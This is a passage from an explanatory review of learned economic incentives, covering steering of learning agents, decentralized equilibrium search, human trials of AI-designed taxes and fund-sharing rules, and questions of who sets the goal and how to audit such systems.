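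This was tested in a stag hunt, a game much like the adoption game. Two players get 5 each if both hunt and 2 each if both gather. If only one hunts, the hunter gets 0 and the gatherer 4. Hunting is the better choice only if the other player hunts with a probability above 2/3, so players who start with less confidence that the other will hunt tend to end up gathering. The leader has 500 steps to bring them to the highest total payoff. The players are either slow learners, with an average learning rate of 0.7, or fast learners, with a rate of 1.0. The table shows how often each payment strategy brought the players within 0.01 of the target, and its total payments.

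| Strategy designed for | Slow learners: success | Slow learners: payments | Fast learners: success | Fast learners: payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Unknown learners | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

This directly measures the harm from a wrong response rule. Treating fast learners as slow wastes money. The opposite mistake usually misses the target, though some of the misses may have been narrow because the tolerance is strict. The strategy in the last row avoids most of the waste and most of the misses by updating its beliefs about the players as it observes them.

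With many followers, there are too many possibilities to track this way. Huang and colleagues also simulated ten followers, each of one of three types, giving 59,049 combinations. For the first 30 steps, the leader chose payments that would help reveal the types, and by then it could identify them almost perfectly. With random payments, this took more than 300 steps. Both methods assume that the true learning rule is one of those the leader considered.

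### Steering without knowing the payoffs

The steering method of Zhang, Farina and colleagues requires the leader to know the followers' payoffs. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to learn those payoffs when the followers are no-regret learners. The leader can't learn them by raising a payment until a follower changes its action, because no-regret learners also respond to past payments and may react late.

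The leader keeps adjusting its payments to hold down the follower's total reward, paying less for actions the follower favours and more for those it avoids. Eventually the average payments cancel out the follower's preferences. If the leader has to pay an average of 0.6 more for one action than for another to make them equally attractive, the follower values the first action 0.6 less. Halving the error in this estimate takes about four times as many rounds.

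The leader can then use what it has learned to steer the other agents. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also let the leader pay permanently if the resulting behaviour is worth the payments. They prove that the leader's average result approaches the best that a leader with full knowledge could achieve in the long run against arbitrary no-regret learners.

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends this to games with several stages in which the leader sees only one outcome per round. The leader simultaneously learns the payoffs, calculates the best equilibrium and steers toward it, a problem that Zhang, Farina and colleagues had left open. Over T rounds, the distance from the target shrinks like T^(−1/4) and the average payment like T^(−1/8).

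The leader in this method labels each round, and followers must learn separately under each label. When the leader uses a new label, followers act with no memory of earlier payments. Software could work this way, but people would probably carry what they had learned from one label to the next.

### Letting followers search for a good equilibrium

Followers can also look for a good equilibrium by themselves, if a designer can choose how they learn. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, propose a method for Markov games that requires neither payments nor a leader during play. Each agent sees the state and its own rewards, but not the other agents' actions or rewards. The method repeats four steps:

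1. Each agent picks a strategy at random and follows it for a while.
2. Each estimates how much it could have gained by switching to its best response.
3. An agent that could have gained more than a set tolerance signals "discontent". Any other agent signals "content" with a probability that rises with its own payoff.
4. If all signal "content", each adds a point to the strategy it used.

In the end, each agent commits to its strategy with the most points. Points are earned only when every agent is content, so only equilibria can earn them, and equilibria with higher welfare earn them more often.

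In the adoption game, suppose a firm with no reason to switch signals "content" with probability 0.5^(3 − payoff). When both firms adopt, both always signal "content". When neither adopts, each signals it with probability 0.25, so both signal it with probability 1/16. When only one adopts, both would gain by switching, so neither signals it. Joint adoption therefore earns points 16 times as often as joint refusal.

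Kiremitci and colleagues prove that the total welfare lost over time, compared with the best equilibrium, has two parts. One part grows logarithmically, and the other grows steadily but is small if agents take few random actions while testing strategies.

The proof assumes that one equilibrium is better than all the others. The server example has two equally good ones, so both users might commit to the fast server, each following a different equilibrium. The method also relies on agents signaling as designed, but an agent can gain influence over the result by making its "content" signals more sensitive to its own payoff.

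The search also takes many steps. The test games had three agents, three states and three actions, which gives each agent 27 strategies and the group 19,683 combinations. Welfare came close to that of the best equilibrium after a million exploration phases of 250 steps each. Ten such agents would have about 200 trillion combinations.

Even a perfect search falls short of the best outcome if that outcome isn't an equilibrium. On the two roads without a toll, everyone uses B in equilibrium, so there is no better equilibrium to find. A larger tolerance lets the agents settle on better outcomes that aren't equilibria, but only if they are willing to give up some of their own payoff.

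### Measuring each part

Most experiments report how much a learned rule improves on some baseline. Measuring the welfare gap and identifying its causes require other comparisons.

The effect of limited instruments is the gap between the best outcome a planner could impose and the best outcome any permitted rule can produce. Both outcomes are easy to calculate for two roads, but neither is known for the simulated economies with trade, so studies of learned taxes usually don't measure the gap.

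The shortfall from imperfect learning is the difference in outcome between the learned rule and the best permitted rule when the same followers respond to both. If there are too many rules to try them all, comparing the learned rule with the best one found by any method gives a minimum for this shortfall. The platform whose learned display rules did worse on average than a hand-designed rule had a learning shortfall of at least 0.04 in consumer surplus. In the item-selling experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the average shortfall of 0.01 with five possible values per buyer came entirely from learning, since some runs had no shortfall.

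To test the response rule, the researcher keeps the leader's rule fixed and replaces the followers with ones that learn differently. Huang and colleagues did this, but most of the other experiments tested the leader's rule on the same kind of follower used in training. The researcher can then retrain the leader with the new followers. The improvement shows how much of the loss a better model of the followers could have prevented. For the city with the capped toll, there would have been no improvement.

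Measuring the effect of followers having several possible responses requires fixing the leader's rule, restarting the followers many times, and reporting the worst result as well as the average. Researchers often repeat the whole training with different random seeds instead, but this also changes the leader's rule, so it mixes this part of the gap with the part caused by imperfect learning. Even with a fixed rule, restarts find only the equilibria that the simulated followers happen to reach. In small games, the optimistic and pessimistic values give the full range of outcomes.

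## Do learned incentives work on people, and who chooses the goal?

The hardest test of a response rule is to replace the simulated followers with people. Several research groups have done this in online games with small cash payments. No government seems to have tried a learned tax or redistribution rule on its population. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of learned economic rules, describes the field as "largely at a proof-of-concept stage".

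### A learned tax on paid players

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, to play a version of Gather-Trade-Build in groups of four. Participants played five-minute games under four tax conditions in random order: no taxes, the US schedule, the Saez schedule and a learned schedule. They earned an average of $11.26 for about half an hour, including a bonus that rose with their utility in the game.

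Zheng and colleagues had to simplify the game for people. They removed trading because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough, and they made building the only action that took effort. People also produced less than the simulated workers, so the researchers cut the income limits of the tax brackets to a third of those in the simulation. They otherwise kept one fixed tax schedule that had done well in simulation, without training the planner further.

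In 51 games with 58 players, the learned tax schedule did about as well as the Saez schedule on equality times productivity, and significantly better than no taxes. In a second batch of 60 games with 51 players, it significantly beat all three alternatives on the sum of players' utilities, weighted toward the poor.

These totals leave out 14 games in which the players produced less than 1,000 coins. Zheng and colleagues dropped them because connection failures and inactive players had spoiled some games. But a tax that discourages work also lowers production, so dropping low-production games could hide some of a tax's harm. The experiment also left out trade, which they considered a major reason for the Saez formula's errors in simulation.

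The planner's training approximated a Stackelberg problem, because the simulated workers kept adapting to its taxes. Real players adapted differently, often blocking each other's access to wood and stone or trapping each other in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do.

### Dividing a common fund

*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) trained a leader on how followers learn and then tested it on people. In the game, four players each decide how much of their money to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and the leader divides it among them. If everyone gets an equal share, a player gets back only 1.6/4 = 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so a selfish player contributes nothing.

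The leader's objective is the highest average payoff. In training, simulated players adjust their contributions in ten steps while the leader's rule stays fixed. The leader then works backwards through those steps to calculate how a different rule would have changed the payoffs. This is a Stackelberg problem with an assumed rule for how players respond, although the objective also counts the payoffs players receive while they are still learning.

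Balaguer and colleagues tested the learned rule on 236 groups of four people, who played ten rounds under each rule they tried. Average payoffs were higher under the learned rule than under four simple alternatives. But many players dropped out, and random actions replaced 39 per cent of all responses. The analysis excluded those actions, but the remaining players had still reacted to them.

One of the simple alternatives is for the leader to return 1.6 coins for each coin contributed. Every player then does best by contributing everything, whatever the others do, so the total payoff in equilibrium is as high as possible. The learned rule can therefore do better only while players are still working out how to respond.

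### A rule trained to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used a similar game but trained the leader to win votes. One player received 10 coins per round, and the other three each received between 2 and 10. The method had four steps:

1. Neural networks learned to imitate people from about 4,000 records of earlier play.
2. The imitation players voted between rules. They tended to prefer the rule that paid them more relative to the coins they had received.
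3. The leader learned a rule that won as many of these votes as possible.
4. New groups of people played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, then voted on which to play again.

The new data could then improve the imitation players, and the process could repeat. The table compares the final rule's performance with that of five alternatives.

| Rival rule | Voters | Votes for the learned rule |
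|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 776 | 66.2% |
| Shares proportional to coins contributed | 740 | 60.8% |
| Shares proportional to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on payoff-maximising players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Decisions by people trained as referees | 244 | 62.4% |

The learned rule was most like the third rival, which rewards a poor player who gives 2 out of 2 coins as much as a rich one who gives 10 out of 10. But the learned rule returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of their coins. When starting amounts were most unequal, it won only 47.4 per cent of the votes against the third rival, which was not reliably different from an even split.

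The fourth rival comes closest to a test of the Stackelberg approach. Its leader was also trained to win votes, but with simulated players who maximised their own earnings. It learned to pay mainly the three poorer players. When real people played under this rule, the rich player soon stopped contributing, and everyone was worse off. When all players started with the same amount, this rule was about as popular as the one trained on imitations of people. In this game, imitating people therefore gave a better response rule than assuming self-interest only when players started with unequal amounts.

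Koster and colleagues thus trained their leader against a fixed model of human behaviour. Its imitation players, like the simulated households that imitated survey data, don't work out a new best response when the rule changes, so the Lucas critique applies to them too. *HCMD-zero* (2022) addresses this by collecting new human data under each improved rule before training the next. Tacchetti and colleagues report that this process started from a random rule and, in about seven cycles, produced one more popular than strong hand-made rules. They also warn that participants may try to influence future rules if they know their behaviour will shape them.

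### Keeping a shared resource alive

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, gave the leader a goal closer to social welfare: the total amount that players kept. A pool starts with 200 units, its maximum. Each round, the leader allocates units to four players, who choose how much to keep and how much to return. Returned units grow by 40 per cent, and the game ends if the pool runs out.

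If the leader hands out the whole pool, the players have to return about 71 per cent of it (1/1.4) to refill it. They can then keep 57 units between them every round. Each player would still earn more in the current round by keeping everything.

This leader also trained on players that imitated people. In the first experiment, 160 groups of four played up to 40 rounds, with 40 groups under each of four rules. Players kept about 2.5 times as much under the learned rule as under the best alternative, which allocated units in proportion to what each player had last returned. Inequality was also lower, with a Gini index of just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4. Under the proportional rule, a player who returned nothing in one round never received anything again. The learned rule usually cut such players off for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. It also divided units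 more equally when the pool was full.

The researchers turned this last observation into a simple formula. It divides a share w of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to past returns, where

w = (pool/200)²².

With 150 units in the pool, w is 0.002, so the allocation is almost entirely proportional. w rises to 0.32 with 190 units and to 1 with 200. In a second experiment, players kept about as much under the formula as under the learned rule, and the formula produced more equal results.

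Koster, Pîslar and colleagues then retrained the leader with the new data and tested it and the formula on 80 groups each. The retrained leader produced a higher total, but the formula again produced more equal outcomes. Players found the formula fairer and easier to understand, and would rather have played with it again. Part of this preference may come from the instructions, which explained how the formula worked but gave only the leader's goal.

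The imitation players predicted these results well, even for the formula, which was not in their training data. That is some evidence against the Lucas critique in this game. In a fourth experiment, groups played three games in a row, and the total that players kept rose from the first game to the third under the retrained leader but fell under the proportional rule. The leader's advantage therefore didn't depend on players being new to the game.

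A leader can also influence behaviour without changing anyone's payoffs directly. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained a planner to recommend which players in a network should be connected. By the end of the game, players cooperated 77.7 per cent of the time in 13 groups with the planner and 42.8 per cent of the time in 11 groups whose connections never changed.

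### Trials outside the laboratory

Some learned policies do affect the public, but they are not the kind of incentive these experiments tested. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a ... Variable Speed Limit Control System*, used a learned policy to set speed limits on 17 miles of motorway near Nashville, starting in March 2024. In six months it made about 35 million decisions, affecting 28 million trips. The crash rate fell by 26 per cent, but this is a preliminary before-and-after comparison, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

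The system's designers trained it in a traffic simulator in which 5 per cent of drivers obeyed the limits, whatever the policy did. The training therefore did not solve a Stackelberg problem. The designers also decided how much weight to give to warning drivers, slowing traffic smoothly and keeping it fast.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,047 school students in Taipei. The learned policy chose the order of exercises in a programming course. Students' incentives were the same in both groups, so the trial did not test their effect. *Personalized Policy Learning through Discrete Experimentation* (2026) studies incentives using an experiment on a video platform, but the platform chose the goal, which was to get users to post more.

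### Two policies and three people

A leader can predict people's responses perfectly and still choose a policy that many of them would reject. Suppose a leader is choosing between two tax policies that would leave three people with these invented incomes, and that each person's utility equals their income.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 100 | 60 |
| Ben | 50 | 45 |
| Carla | 10 | 25 |
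| Plain sum | 160 | 130 |
| Sum weighted toward the poor | 23.1 | 38.0 |

The weights are again inversely proportional to income. Under policy A they are 1/13, 2/13 and 10/13, so the weighted sum is 300/13, or about 23.1. The plain sum is higher under A, but the weighted sum is higher under B. No further data about taxpayers could settle which policy is better, because the two measures give different weight to Carla's gain of 15 relative to the other two people's combined loss of 45.

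The result of the Mechanical Turk trial also depended on the measure, since the learned schedule roughly tied with the Saez schedule on one and clearly beat it on the other.

A vote between the two policies would not be neutral either. If each person votes for the policy that gives them the higher income, Anna and Ben choose A, and Carla is outvoted. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that training a leader to win votes could favour a majority at a minority's expense. They consider this less of a problem in their game, where the disadvantaged players outnumbered the advantaged one. They suggest adding protections for minorities to the leader's objective.

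### Voting on the goal

In a 2024 position paper, *Position: Social Environment Design Should be Further Developed*, Edwin Zhang, Sadie Zhao and colleagues propose that people vote on the goal instead of the policy. Each round of their scheme, called Social Environment Design, works as follows:

1. Participants report their preferences, and a voting rule turns these into a social welfare function.
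2. The leader chooses the rules of the economy that maximise this function, given how the participants will respond.
3. The participants pursue their own interests under those rules for a number of steps.
4. A new vote takes place, and the economy continues from where it was.

The second step is a Stackelberg problem. Possible goals include the plain sum, the income of the worst-off person, and Nash welfare, which is the nth root of the product of all n people's utilities. Nash welfare is about 36.8 for policy A and 40.7 for policy B, so B is better by that measure.

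The proposal includes an example in which players pick apples and the leader taxes them. The leader maximises

η × total apples + (1 − η) × apples of the player with the fewest,

where η is between 0 and 1 and equals the players' average selfishness. The paper provides code for this game but no experimental results.

If the leader applied this goal to the incomes in the table, it would choose A whenever η is above 1/3. Suppose each person names a value for η and the leader uses the average. Anna wants 0.6, Ben 0.2 and Carla 0.1, so the average is 0.3 and the leader chooses B. If Anna asks for 1 instead, the average rises to 0.43 and the leader chooses A. Edwin Zhang and colleagues allow for untruthful reports in their model, but they leave open whether the leader can give people a reason to be honest.

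They list other open problems. A voting rule has to combine conflicting preferences without overriding minorities, and the simulated population has to represent the real one. Simulated people should make human mistakes, such as procrastinating or fearing losses too much, and their behaviour should depend on whether they trust the leader. The economy may never settle into an equilibrium, so it is unclear what an optimal leader would be. Nobody knows how well the approach would work with millions of people, or who should be responsible when a policy does harm.

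### What stops the leader from serving itself?

Leading is an advantage. In the Atari trade, the seller and the buyer each did better when they led. A government or platform that can predict everyone's response could use that power to raise revenue or win re-election. Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could use a future version of their system to increase inequality and "hide this action behind the results of an AI system". Edwin Zhang and colleagues point out that human policy-makers already favour special interests, and they see voting on the goal as a way to bring leaders closer to the public. Their model also lets the leader's own preferences influence the goal, so that it can describe a seller who wants only revenue, but a public leader would need to have no such influence.

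Voting gives followers some control, but they can judge only the options they see, and a leader might offer two policies that both serve its interests. Even a fair vote on the goal doesn't show whether the leader then pursued it. Tacchetti and colleagues add that votes and numerical rewards capture only part of democracy, because they leave out deliberation, institutions and elected representatives.

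Edwin Zhang and colleagues also include a limit on how far the leader can move from an initial set of rules. This restrains a good leader as much as a selfish one, as the legal cap on road B's toll did. The limit would also have to be measured from the original rules. If the leader could move the toll by 0.2 from the previous round's level, it could reach any toll within a few rounds.

Public rules make it easier for people to see what the leader is doing. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues gave their vote-winning leader no memory, so its rule depends only on the current round's contributions and fits on a two-dimensional chart. The resource formula is even simpler, but the retrained leader produced a higher total. People who understand a rule may still not accept who made it. Players in the voting experiment didn't know whether a program or a person was dividing the fund, and Koster and colleagues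 think some might have preferred a human referee had they known.

An audit can test whether a policy serves the leader's stated goal. Suppose the leader that tolled one of two identical roads for revenue had said it wanted to shorten journeys. An auditor who knew the travel times could calculate that the toll made the average journey longer, so the leader either wanted revenue or had made a mistake.

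To do this for a learned tax, an auditor would need the code, the welfare function and the model of how taxpayers respond. Zheng and colleagues call for inspectable code and full transparency in any policy built on economic simulations. The auditor would also have to compare the model with real behaviour, since a leader could justify almost any tax by assuming a convenient response. Even then, the auditor couldn't determine whether the goal was the right one. Koster and colleagues would have elected representatives decide whether to put a policy into practice, and use AI only to help develop the options.
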